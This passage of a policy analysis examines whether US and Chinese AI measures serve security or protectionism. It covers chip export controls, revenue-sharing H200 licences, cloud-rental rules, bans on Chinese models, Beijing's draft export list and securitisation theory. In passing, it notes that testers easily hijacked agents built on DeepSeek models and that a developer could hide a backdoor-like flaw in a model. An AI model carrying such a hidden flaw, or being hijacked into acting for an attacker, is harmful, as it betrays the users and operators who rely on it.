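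The list has also become part of trade bargaining. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea the next month, the United States suspended the extension for a year and China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The American suspension is hard to reconcile with treating the subsidiaries as an urgent danger, although the exchange was not purely commercial, since rare earths also have military uses.

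### The H20 and H200, for a share of the revenue

The clearest evidence against Washington's security argument comes from its decisions on two Nvidia chips. After the government allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it had made the chips part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

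The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports and the country's export control law forbids fees for licence applications. It also made little sense as a security measure, since a payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military.

Trump then approved sales of the H200 in December 2025, this time in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, so it is hard to see why it was safe to sell in December if the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April.

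The licensing terms of January 2026 contained real precautions. The House committee lists volume limits, customer screening, controls on remote access and independent testing in the United States. The testing also brought the chips into the country, where the government could collect its 25 per cent as a tariff.

Supporters of these sales also appeal to security, arguing that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips remain dependent on an American supplier and leave Huawei with less money to improve its own. The House committee thinks this underestimates what China would gain. It cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach leading Chinese companies, while American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. It also quotes Wei Shaojun, of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, saying that "the purpose of importing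 is to catch up better". Both arguments are plausible, so officials can defend either selling or banning the same chip on security grounds, which makes it hard to judge the policy by its stated purpose.

The sales have been slow to start. The committee reports that Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026), a strongly pro-Chinese article on the Chinese news portal Sina, says that Chinese companies were still not buying H200s in July, and quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang predicting zero sales in China for the next two quarters. If so, Washington had compromised much of the principle behind its controls for little revenue.

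### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that cloud computing was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House committee nonetheless describes this legal renting as a way to "bypass" the controls. It cites reports that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia.

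The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has two main parts. The first requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, so ByteDance can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.

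*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Chips in data centres that operate as a single network are counted together. ByteDance's reported B200s would exceed the threshold roughly a hundred times over. The threshold still allows serious work, since 760 H200s could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about five months.

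The bureau worries that large data centres can train models useful for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products, because it considers them less dangerous. This exemption helps ByteDance and Alibaba, and suggests that the bureau made some effort to fit the rule to the threat. It also creates work for inspectors, because a company could later use the same chips to train a language model, which would require a licence.

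The second part is the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert advanced chips. The public evidence is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia. In August 2025, for example, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with hiding the destination of at least 21 shipments by sending them through those countries. Sina reports that Kratsios has also accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips through Thailand.

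This part has a more suspicious exemption, for companies based in the United States. They do not need the new country licence, provided that the seller reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian or Japanese company can. The security defence is that American regulators can inspect and punish American companies more effectively. That is true, but it is a less convincing reason to put a reputable Japanese company at the same disadvantage as an unknown local dealer. American companies still need a licence to supply a lot of computing power from these data centres to Chinese customers.

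The first part of the rule gives Americans a second advantage. It covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. The House committee had wanted restrictions on American cloud providers as well. If the threat is a Chinese company's access to computing power, the data centre's location shouldn't matter much, although American authorities can watch one in Virginia more closely than one in Johor.

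The rule's authorship was also unusual. The accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury, which leads trade talks with China, and the National Security Council. Officials will decide on licences case by case, which would make it easy to relax the rule quietly as part of a deal. But Washington let it take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, when postponing it would have been an obvious concession.

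Existing data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from that date to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chips. Washington may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, including by restricting their exports to the United States. Such export restrictions would put commercial pressure on companies that have nothing to do with AI.

### Beijing's objection and the American reply

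Beijing's complaint that Washington overstretches the concept of national security predates the November rule. In June 2026, when Washington was closing what it called loopholes in the chip rules, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian accused it of abusing controls "under the pretext of national security" and demanded an end to "discriminatory measures" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). After the rule was issued, the ministry added that Washington was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and departing from the two presidents' consensus, Global Times reported.

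Beijing's larger complaint is that the United States wants to control the computing power everyone else needs and then decide who may develop AI. When the first chip rules appeared in October 2022, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". Xi made the same point more gently at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, saying that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo.

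Beijing is partly right, because American officials' own statements show that Washington wants to hold China back. Three weeks before the first chip rules, Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule because it would both keep chips from "ill-intentioned hands" and protect "America's lead in the AI race".

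The United States replies that holding China back is itself the security measure. Chips sold for medical research can also train a model that finds flaws in foreign networks. Washington cannot inspect every Chinese data centre, and it does not trust Chinese companies to refuse their government. It therefore restricts the whole country's access to the best chips while letting most other trade continue.

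Whether this is reasonable depends on how much military advantage general progress in AI brings. If the advantage is large, rules that cover only military buyers would fail, because armies can use civilian models. If it is small, Washington is imposing large costs on Chinese and American businesses for little protection. The evidence is still limited, since China's armed forces want AI but have apparently not deployed the leading models widely.

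On balance, protectionism is a poor explanation for the chip controls as a whole. They cost American chipmakers sales and give Huawei a protected home market that Beijing might otherwise have had to create itself. American AI developers benefit, but Washington's stated reason is at least plausible and has changed little between two very different administrations. The H20 and H200 deals suggest that the Trump administration will give up some security for revenue or trade concessions, but they also helped Chinese buyers, so they do not make the controls protectionist. The strongest support for Beijing's charge is the exemption for American companies in five countries.

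### Restrictions on Chinese models

The security argument for keeping Chinese AI apps off government devices is much simpler. Someone who uses DeepSeek's own app sends questions and files to servers in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia soon followed. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, proposed in Congress that February, would create a similar federal rule. The No AdversarialAI Act, introduced in June 2025, would go further and, with some exceptions, bar federal agencies from using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

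Chinese companies lose few customers to these measures, and a government can choose its own suppliers without closing the wider market. The measures are harder to justify when an agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because the model then sends no data to China. Other risks remain, such as hijacking. In the American government's tests, attackers easily hijacked agents running on DeepSeek's models. But an agency could address that risk by setting a security standard for all models, including American ones.

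In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a broader bill that would have prohibited imports of AI technology developed in China, which could have made it illegal for an American to download a Chinese model. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the press reported that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese models. Officials publicly defended open models in general, and Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened companies accused of covert distillation, writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

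Axios reported that the administration had also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List over the risks of their open models, and that this would effectively cut off American access without a licence. That probably overstates the effect, because the list restricts what suppliers may send to a company but does not stop anyone from downloading what the company has already published. Washington listed Z.ai in January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, for helping to modernise China's military, yet Hugging Face was still able to use its GLM-5.2 model in 2026. A listing could frighten off cautious customers and make it harder for a developer to obtain American technology, but stopping Americans from obtaining the weights would take a separate prohibition.

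### The start-ups' letter

On 22 July 2026 a new group called the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration to oppose a broad ban. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter as an appeal by nearly 200 American start-ups and names Y Combinator, which invests in young companies, and the privacy company Proton among the signatories. But in Global Times' account of the original Politico story, "nearly 200" is the number of start-ups in the association, and the text reproduced by Sina is also written in the association's name. It is therefore safest to describe the letter as coming from an association of nearly 200 start-ups, as there is no reliable count of individual signatures.

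The much larger signatory counts refer to a different letter, the industry statement that Nvidia's Huang published two days later. It had 25 signatories at first, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026), and 32 by the time of Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that the number had passed 270 by 3 August. The counts differ mostly because they were made at different times.

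The start-ups argued that a ban would not stop Chinese models from spreading, since anyone outside the United States could still download them. They said it would only raise costs for American companies that can't afford to train their own models or pay for the best closed ones. In their letter, they cited a survey of Y Combinator founders in which almost half of the companies that responded ran most of their work for customers on open-weight models, usually on their own computers or those of American providers. They did not say how many of those models were Chinese.

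The association accepted some restrictions, including stricter rules when agencies use a model in government, national security or critical infrastructure and a company controlled by a foreign adversary develops or operates it. It also accepted checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, and measures against fraud and model theft. For models that anyone can download, it wanted the government to show that publishing the weights creates a much greater danger than offering similar access online, and that a narrower safeguard would not work. It also asked that every control have a stated aim and a review date.

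These companies stand to gain from cheap models, and some of the figures cited in their support need careful reading. Sina says that Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies process through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 46 per cent by mid-2026. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and prices, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The figure is therefore good evidence that Chinese models matter to some American businesses, but much weaker evidence of their importance to the economy as a whole.

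Commercial interests also help explain the larger companies' positions. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Google and OpenAI signed the industry letter although they sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Sina says that Anthropic and OpenAI were demanding a ban. That is hard to believe of OpenAI because it signed the letter, and its co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he had not discussed a ban with the administration. Anthropic's decision not to sign does not show that it wanted a ban.

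### Who gains and who loses

| Measure | Likely losers | Likely winners |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling advanced chips to China | Nvidia, AMD, Chinese AI developers | Huawei, American AI developers |
| H200 licences with a 25 per cent payment | Huawei, if Chinese companies buy the chips | Nvidia, Chinese AI developers, the US Treasury |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | ByteDance, Alibaba and the data centres that serve them | American AI developers |
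| Chip licences for five more countries | Local and other foreign data-centre operators | American cloud companies |
| Bans on government devices | DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, slightly | American companies that sell AI to government |
| General ban on Chinese models (not adopted) | American start-ups and hosting companies, Chinese developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

A general ban on Chinese models would do badly on the first three questions of the test. It would remove cheap foreign competitors from the American market, which is close to the definition of protectionism. It would do little about the misuse that Bessent describes, because hackers like those who attacked French supermarkets could still download the models without American permission. It would also ignore American open-weight models, even though users can remove the safeguards from those too. The fourth question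 is harder to answer because no such ban exists, though Bessent has already presented sanctions as a response to the alleged copying of American companies' models, a largely commercial grievance.

Narrower controls have a reasonable security justification. A Chinese developer could deliberately hide a flaw in its model, and testers might not find it. This matters most when the model controls a power station or writes code for a bank, and much less when it summarises restaurant reviews. A rule for sensitive uses would address the danger while leaving most of the market open.

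Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Cursor's Composer 2, which the company built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, would be a difficult case. Banning it would take a successful product away from an American company, but if it were exempt, a little extra training by an American company might be enough to make a banned Chinese model legal, with any hidden flaw still in it.

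## Are Chinese controls on AI a security measure or protectionism?

China's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia's chips is close to plain protectionism. Retaliation better explains the rare-earth controls of October 2025 and the antitrust case against Nvidia, while the rules that keep ChatGPT out of China are mainly about censorship. The draft export controls of October 2026 include some real security measures, but much of the list seems designed to keep valuable technology under Chinese control.

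The table applies the same four questions to China as to the American controls, and adds the explanation that best fits the evidence.

| Measure | Shields Chinese sellers? | Fits the stated reason? | Applies to everyone? | Bargained away? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth controls | No, it costs them sales | Partly | All foreign buyers | Yes, within a month | Retaliation and leverage |
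| Antitrust case against Nvidia | A little | Hard to tell | One company | Apparently | Retaliation |
| Pressure to avoid American chips | Yes | Poorly | No, Chinese chips are exempt | Relaxed for some H200 orders | Protectionism, and fear of losing supplies |
| Ban on Meta's purchase of Manus | No | Beijing gave little detail | Foreign buyers | No | Denying technology to a rival |
| Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | Not directly | Well for hacking tools, less well for the rest | All countries, but some get easier terms | Not so far | Security, and keeping a technical lead |
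| Rules for public AI services | Yes | Yes, if the aim is censorship | Formally, yes | No | Political control |

### Rare earths

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM announced new controls on rare earths under China's export control law. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship some products between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the products' value. According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, China had never claimed such power over trade outside its borders. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) lists other steps MOFCOM took at the same time, including controls on some lithium batteries and additions to its Unreliable Entity List of foreign companies.

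Rare earths matter to AI because chipmaking machines contain magnets and lasers made with them. MOFCOM planned to review export applications case by case if the buyer wanted to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment for producing either. The same review would have applied to research on AI with potential military uses, a category that could include almost any capable model. MOFCOM could still have approved these exports, but a foreign chipmaker would have had to tell the ministry what it was building and for whom.

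MOFCOM justified the controls by citing the military importance of medium and heavy rare earths at a time of frequent conflicts. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called them a "global supply chain power grab". Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that a MOFCOM spokesman also presented the controls as a response to the American rule of 29 September covering companies at least half owned by listed companies. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan, in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, likewise begins with the American rule and dates China's response to ten days later. The Chinese measures included their own 50 per cent rule.

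Chinese officials could hardly have drafted such elaborate controls in ten days, so they had probably prepared them earlier and waited for an occasion to use them. Retaliation therefore explains the controls' timing better than their design, which would give Beijing lasting leverage over foreign chipmakers. That autumn, Beijing agreed to pause the controls until 10 November 2026 in exchange for Washington suspending its own rule. The law firm Pillsbury warned clients that the legal framework remained intact and that China could reactivate the controls early.

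MOFCOM is sometimes open about retaliating. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). Two weeks later Beijing took measures against 56 American organisations. MOFCOM (2026) said it had acted to protect national security and meet non-proliferation obligations, but also in response to Washington's "egregious practice" of listing Chinese companies.

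### The antitrust case against Nvidia

China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia on 9 December 2024. It said Nvidia might have broken the conditions under which the regulator approved its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. One condition required Nvidia to keep supplying the Chinese market on fair and reasonable terms. Chinese law allows fines of 1 to 10 per cent of a company's sales in the previous year.

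Nvidia may well have broken that condition when American law forced it to stop selling its best chips in China. If that was the complaint, the regulator was punishing Nvidia for obeying the US government. The regulator has not published enough detail to tell.

The dates of China's investigation into Nvidia suggest retaliation. It began a week after Washington tightened its chip controls. On 15 September 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid, the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was leading the American team, complained about the timing, but Washington had added another batch of Chinese organisations to the Entity List three days earlier.

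In the deal that Trump and Xi reached that autumn, China promised to end its investigations of American chip companies, according to the White House's summary. The regulator does not appear to have fined Nvidia since. A government can settle a sincere antitrust case, but doing so through a trade deal is unusual and casts some doubt on whether the investigations were really about antitrust.

### Pressure on chip buyers

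Chinese officials discourage companies from buying American AI chips but have not published a general ban, so there is often no rule to read or challenge. In August 2025, shortly after the Cyberspace Administration questioned Nvidia about back doors in the H20, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government work. The next month, the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China.

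Later measures had more to do with money. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones. According to the Financial Times, some local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres, but not for those running on foreign chips.

The risk of a back door could justify keeping a chip out of a military or government data centre, much as some American states keep DeepSeek off official devices. It is a weaker reason to stop ByteDance from using the chip to recommend videos. Cheap electricity makes Huawei's less efficient chips more competitive but does not protect against back doors. The Financial Times reported that regulators had acted after concluding that Chinese chips were now as good as the Nvidia models still on sale in China.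 If so, regulators seem to have given the quality of Chinese chips at least as much weight as the danger of using Nvidia's.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly said in December 2025 that China was turning down the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. The sudden stop to H20 sales that April had given Beijing a good reason to want it. Even a Chinese official who fully believed Nvidia's denial could worry about depending on a supplier whose sales the American government can stop.

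This is a security argument, but it leads to a protectionist policy and leaves Chinese AI developers with worse chips in the meantime. American controls have made the argument much easier for Huawei's supporters to win. But China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022, so the pressure on buyers isn't only a reaction to those controls.

### Meta and Manus

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (南风窗), gives the most detailed account of the failed sale of Manus, an AI agent that became popular in the spring of 2025. The company moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion and build its technology into products such as Meta AI.

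Several Chinese ministries started investigating less than two weeks later. In April 2026 the office in China's National Development and Reform Commission that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

Beijing did not explain in any detail what danger Manus's sale to Meta posed. Manus was a general-purpose agent with no obvious military role, and Meta had plenty of engineers who could build one. The ban did not protect a Chinese seller from competition either, and it cost the Chinese founders a great deal of money. Beijing seems to have worried that other start-ups would follow. Nanfengchuang describes the deal as developing technology in China, setting up a shell company in Singapore and selling the package to an American giant. A research institute at Fudan University called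 this going abroad by "taking a bath", meaning that a company first washes off its Chinese origins.

Beijing exercised long-arm jurisdiction of its own when it stopped an American company from buying one based in Singapore. It could argue that Chinese engineers developed the technology in China, but American officials make much the same argument about chips that contain American designs.

In May 2025 Semafor reported that the US Treasury was asking the American venture firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus, under rules that restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The US concern was that the investment might strengthen China, whereas the American takeover of Manus that China blocked might have strengthened the United States.

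### The draft list of 23 technologies

China's catalogue of controlled technologies has two parts. Companies may not export anything on the prohibited list and need a licence to export anything on the restricted list, as Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) explains. The government revises the catalogue fairly often. In July 2025, it added a battery technology and removed three other items.

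On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry (商务部, 2026) proposed a much larger revision, which would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and China's regulations on technology trade. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 of the technologies as prohibited and 26 as restricted.

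The prohibited AI items include the core technology of models trained on what China classes as "core data", and high-performance agents made for defence, critical infrastructure or sensitive government work. They also include AI techniques for generating and mutating malicious code. Techniques for finding software flaws with AI would be on the restricted list, so a company could still apply to export them.

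Nanfengchuang sets out the thresholds for other technologies. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models.

The controls would also restrict agents that can split a job into at least 20 subtasks with enough accuracy, and some technologies for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. They would cover chip designs at 14 nanometres and below, a fairly low technical threshold, but Chinese companies could still sell the finished chips abroad.

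The amount of calculation in training is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which never came into force, used the same figure of 10²⁶ to decide which closed models' weights would need an export licence. It also exempted models whose weights were already public.

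China's draft similarly exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3 and the open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, yet Nanfengchuang expects the controls to make no real difference to them because anyone can already download the weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the limit but is closed, so a foreign bank that wanted to run it on its own servers would presumably have to wait for a licence.

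A company that has not yet published a restricted model would qualify for an automatic licence to release it, in most cases as soon as it reported the release, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), which reproduces MOFCOM's questions and answers in full. Technology exports to data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad would also qualify. This is a light burden, but it gives the government a point at which it could stop a release. Officials had considered going further. In July they talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to the Reuters report on AsiaOne. Trivium China, a research firm, said at the time that both governments were restricting the spread of Chinese models, with Beijing limiting how far they could spread abroad and Washington limiting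 their entry into the United States.

The list does not appear to be final. The public had until 15 November to comment, and no finished version seems to have come out by early December. But since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or let its owner come under foreign control. A repeat of the Manus sale would almost certainly fall under the last of these. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad.

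### MOFCOM's reasons and Washington's

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the revision would guard against technology getting out of control and spreading improperly. The same sentence covers biomedicine and solar panels, so "out of control" must partly mean out of the government's control, although in English it sounds like a warning about rogue AI. The spokesperson was clearer about AI, warning in Xinhua's version of the interview that terrorists or other hostile groups could obtain AI that writes malicious code and use it against infrastructure or military systems. MOFCOM also wanted to keep AI under human control.

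China's argument is close to the one American officials make about chips and models like Mythos. Both governments argue that civilian AI can become a weapon and that nobody can fully control where it goes after export. MOFCOM also defended the draft by pointing out that other major economies have export controls. That is a fair point, but it makes it harder to treat American controls as illegitimate merely because they invoke national security. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) mentions a closer American parallel from June 2026, when the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on security grounds, a restriction it later lifted.

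Only parts of the draft fit MOFCOM's stated fear. Banning the export of malicious-code techniques makes obvious sense. But if MOFCOM is worried about hackers getting a powerful model, publicly releasing its weights is the most dangerous kind of export, and the draft makes that the easiest. Exempting API access from the controls is defensible on security grounds because the developer keeps control of the model. But security doesn't justify requiring a licence to install a model on one foreign bank's computers while letting everyone download it.

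The draft makes more sense as a way to stop a foreign company from acquiring know-how that its rivals can't get. Cui Fan told Global Times that the catalogue protects China's "economic and technological rights and interests" and stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. An unnamed solar executive told the same paper that the draft would let China open up mature technologies while protecting advanced ones. Neither speaks for the government, but their explanation fits the top-ten condition, which is based on a model's lead over competitors, not the harm it could do. A model could drop out of the top ten without becoming any safer.

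Washington's chip rules also try to preserve a lead, but they name China and a few other countries, whereas MOFCOM says its catalogue is not aimed at anyone. That is true of the text, although members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, would get easier terms for joint projects. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Chan that the move could be seen as a response to Western countries' own sovereignty requirements on technology. That may be part of the reason, but unlike the rare-earth controls, the draft does not respond to any single American measure, and it came three weeks after a friendly summit.

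### Who closed the Chinese market to American models?

China's rules for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They are based on the country's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. A company whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. Its model must also uphold "core socialist values". The US Trade Representative's office has listed China's internet blocking as a trade barrier for years.

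Under technical guidance from February 2024, a company tests its model on 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of forbidden questions. The guidance told companies that built on someone else's model to choose a registered one. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. The leading American developers do not seem to have applied to register, and Apple turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones sold in China.

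The main purpose of China's AI rules is censorship. Carnegie Endowment (2023) traces the country's rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI and finds that controlling information was a central goal of all three. The government also enforces its AI rules against Chinese companies, even though this does them some harm. In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba removed customised agents from Doubao and Qwen, and in some cases users' old conversations with them, before new rules on humanlike AI took effect, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). A government that only wanted to help its companies would not do this. Chinese companies still benefit from the rules, because they don't have to compete with ChatGPT at home.

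Chinese developers might not have to compete with American AI services even without Beijing's controls. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it did not offer the service in China. In February 2023, according to Nikkei, Chinese regulators told Tencent and Ant Group not to provide access to it. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers' API traffic in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. Anthropic argued that Beijing could force such companies to share data or help its military. American law did not generally require these bans, which also protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors distilling their models.

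Either side's barrier would be enough on its own to keep American consumer chatbots out of China, so it makes little sense to give each side a percentage of the blame. If OpenAI opened ChatGPT to China, the Cyberspace Administration would block it or demand censorship that OpenAI would find hard to defend at home. OpenAI and Anthropic would still refuse Chinese customers if China dropped its rules.

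China's 2023 rules, however, exempt companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese carmaker's engineers could therefore in principle write code with Claude, subject to data rules. The main barrier to such business use is the American developers' bans. The thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic says it found suggest that many Chinese customers would use Claude if they could, though some wanted it to train a competitor.

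## Why does one accusation tend to bring another?

Some of these exchanges start with real misconduct, but that doesn't explain why governments usually answer one accusation with another. A counter-accusation is easier to make than a rebuttal, because it doesn't require a government to open its own records, and it is popular at home. Each government also tends to take the other's complaint as a sign of hostility, which makes its own next complaint easier to believe. The evidence suggests more than one cause, but it doesn't show how much of the alarm on either side is sincere.

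In a typical sequence that began in June 2026, both governments could describe every step they took as defensive. On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. Beijing retaliated on 22 June against targets that included two American rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, 观察者网 reports. The next day Bessent warned, without naming China, that any attempt to "weaponise supply chains" would bring retaliation. By the end of July he was comparing the rivalry to an underwater water polo match and complaining that China had been "kicking" the United States over both rare earths and AI theft, according to *Bessent highlights Trump economy* (Revell, 2026).

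### Five explanations

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually an official, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the nation, and asks for measures outside the normal rules. The issue is securitised only if the audience accepts the claim. The term applies whether the threat is real or invented.

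John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. No government stands above states to protect them, so they arm for their own safety. This makes their neighbours less safe, the neighbours arm in turn, and everyone can end up worse off even if nobody wanted a fight. Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is most severe when attack is easier than defence and states can't tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Even a peaceful state then has reason to build up quickly.

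The other explanations are simpler. Governments may make accusations to gain leverage before a summit, or to please voters and companies at home. They may also just be reporting what the other side has done.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Securitisation | Talk of national survival, then exceptional measures that the audience accepts | Alarming language that leaves ordinary politics much as it was |
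| Security dilemma | Alarm in private as well as in public; defensive steps that the other side takes for aggression | Officials who privately think the threat is small |
| Bargaining | Charges before summits that fade after a deal | Charges with no meeting in sight, or soon after an agreement |
| Domestic politics and companies | Charges that suit influential groups at home | Charges that damage those groups |
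| Real misconduct | Charges that follow discoveries, with the best evidence behind the boldest | Bold charges with little evidence |

More than one of these can apply to the same charge. A company that reports a real intrusion may also want tighter controls on its competitors.

### Why AI suits the pattern

AI is close to the worst case in Jervis's scheme, in which attackers have the advantage and offensive capabilities are hard to tell from defensive ones. Chips used to recommend videos can also train a military model, and a model that finds software flaws helps both those who repair the software and those who break into it. Attackers don't always have the advantage, but a country without early access to a model like Mythos can't count on repairing its software before attackers exploit the flaws.

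People on each side judge such a model largely by who owns it. "Imagine if China had built Mythos," Amodei told Good Morning America in June 2026. He predicted that China would have used it to attack the United States and to help Russia in Ukraine. Chinese officials reportedly see Mythos, which is American-owned, as a potential offensive weapon.

AI development is also hard to observe. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a shopping assistant or a hacking tool. Governments therefore judge each other's intentions from indirect signs such as laws, leaks and speeches, and may even treat a company director's essay as evidence of a rival country's plans.

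Only a few companies build the leading models, and they can easily present their interests as the nation's. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, makes this point in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He says that once people believe AI will decide national security, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for competitors to enter the industry. Liu was talking about American companies, but Huawei has benefited in much the same way.

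### China in American arguments

American politicians and companies mostly agree that China must not win, but they use this to defend policies that conflict with one another.

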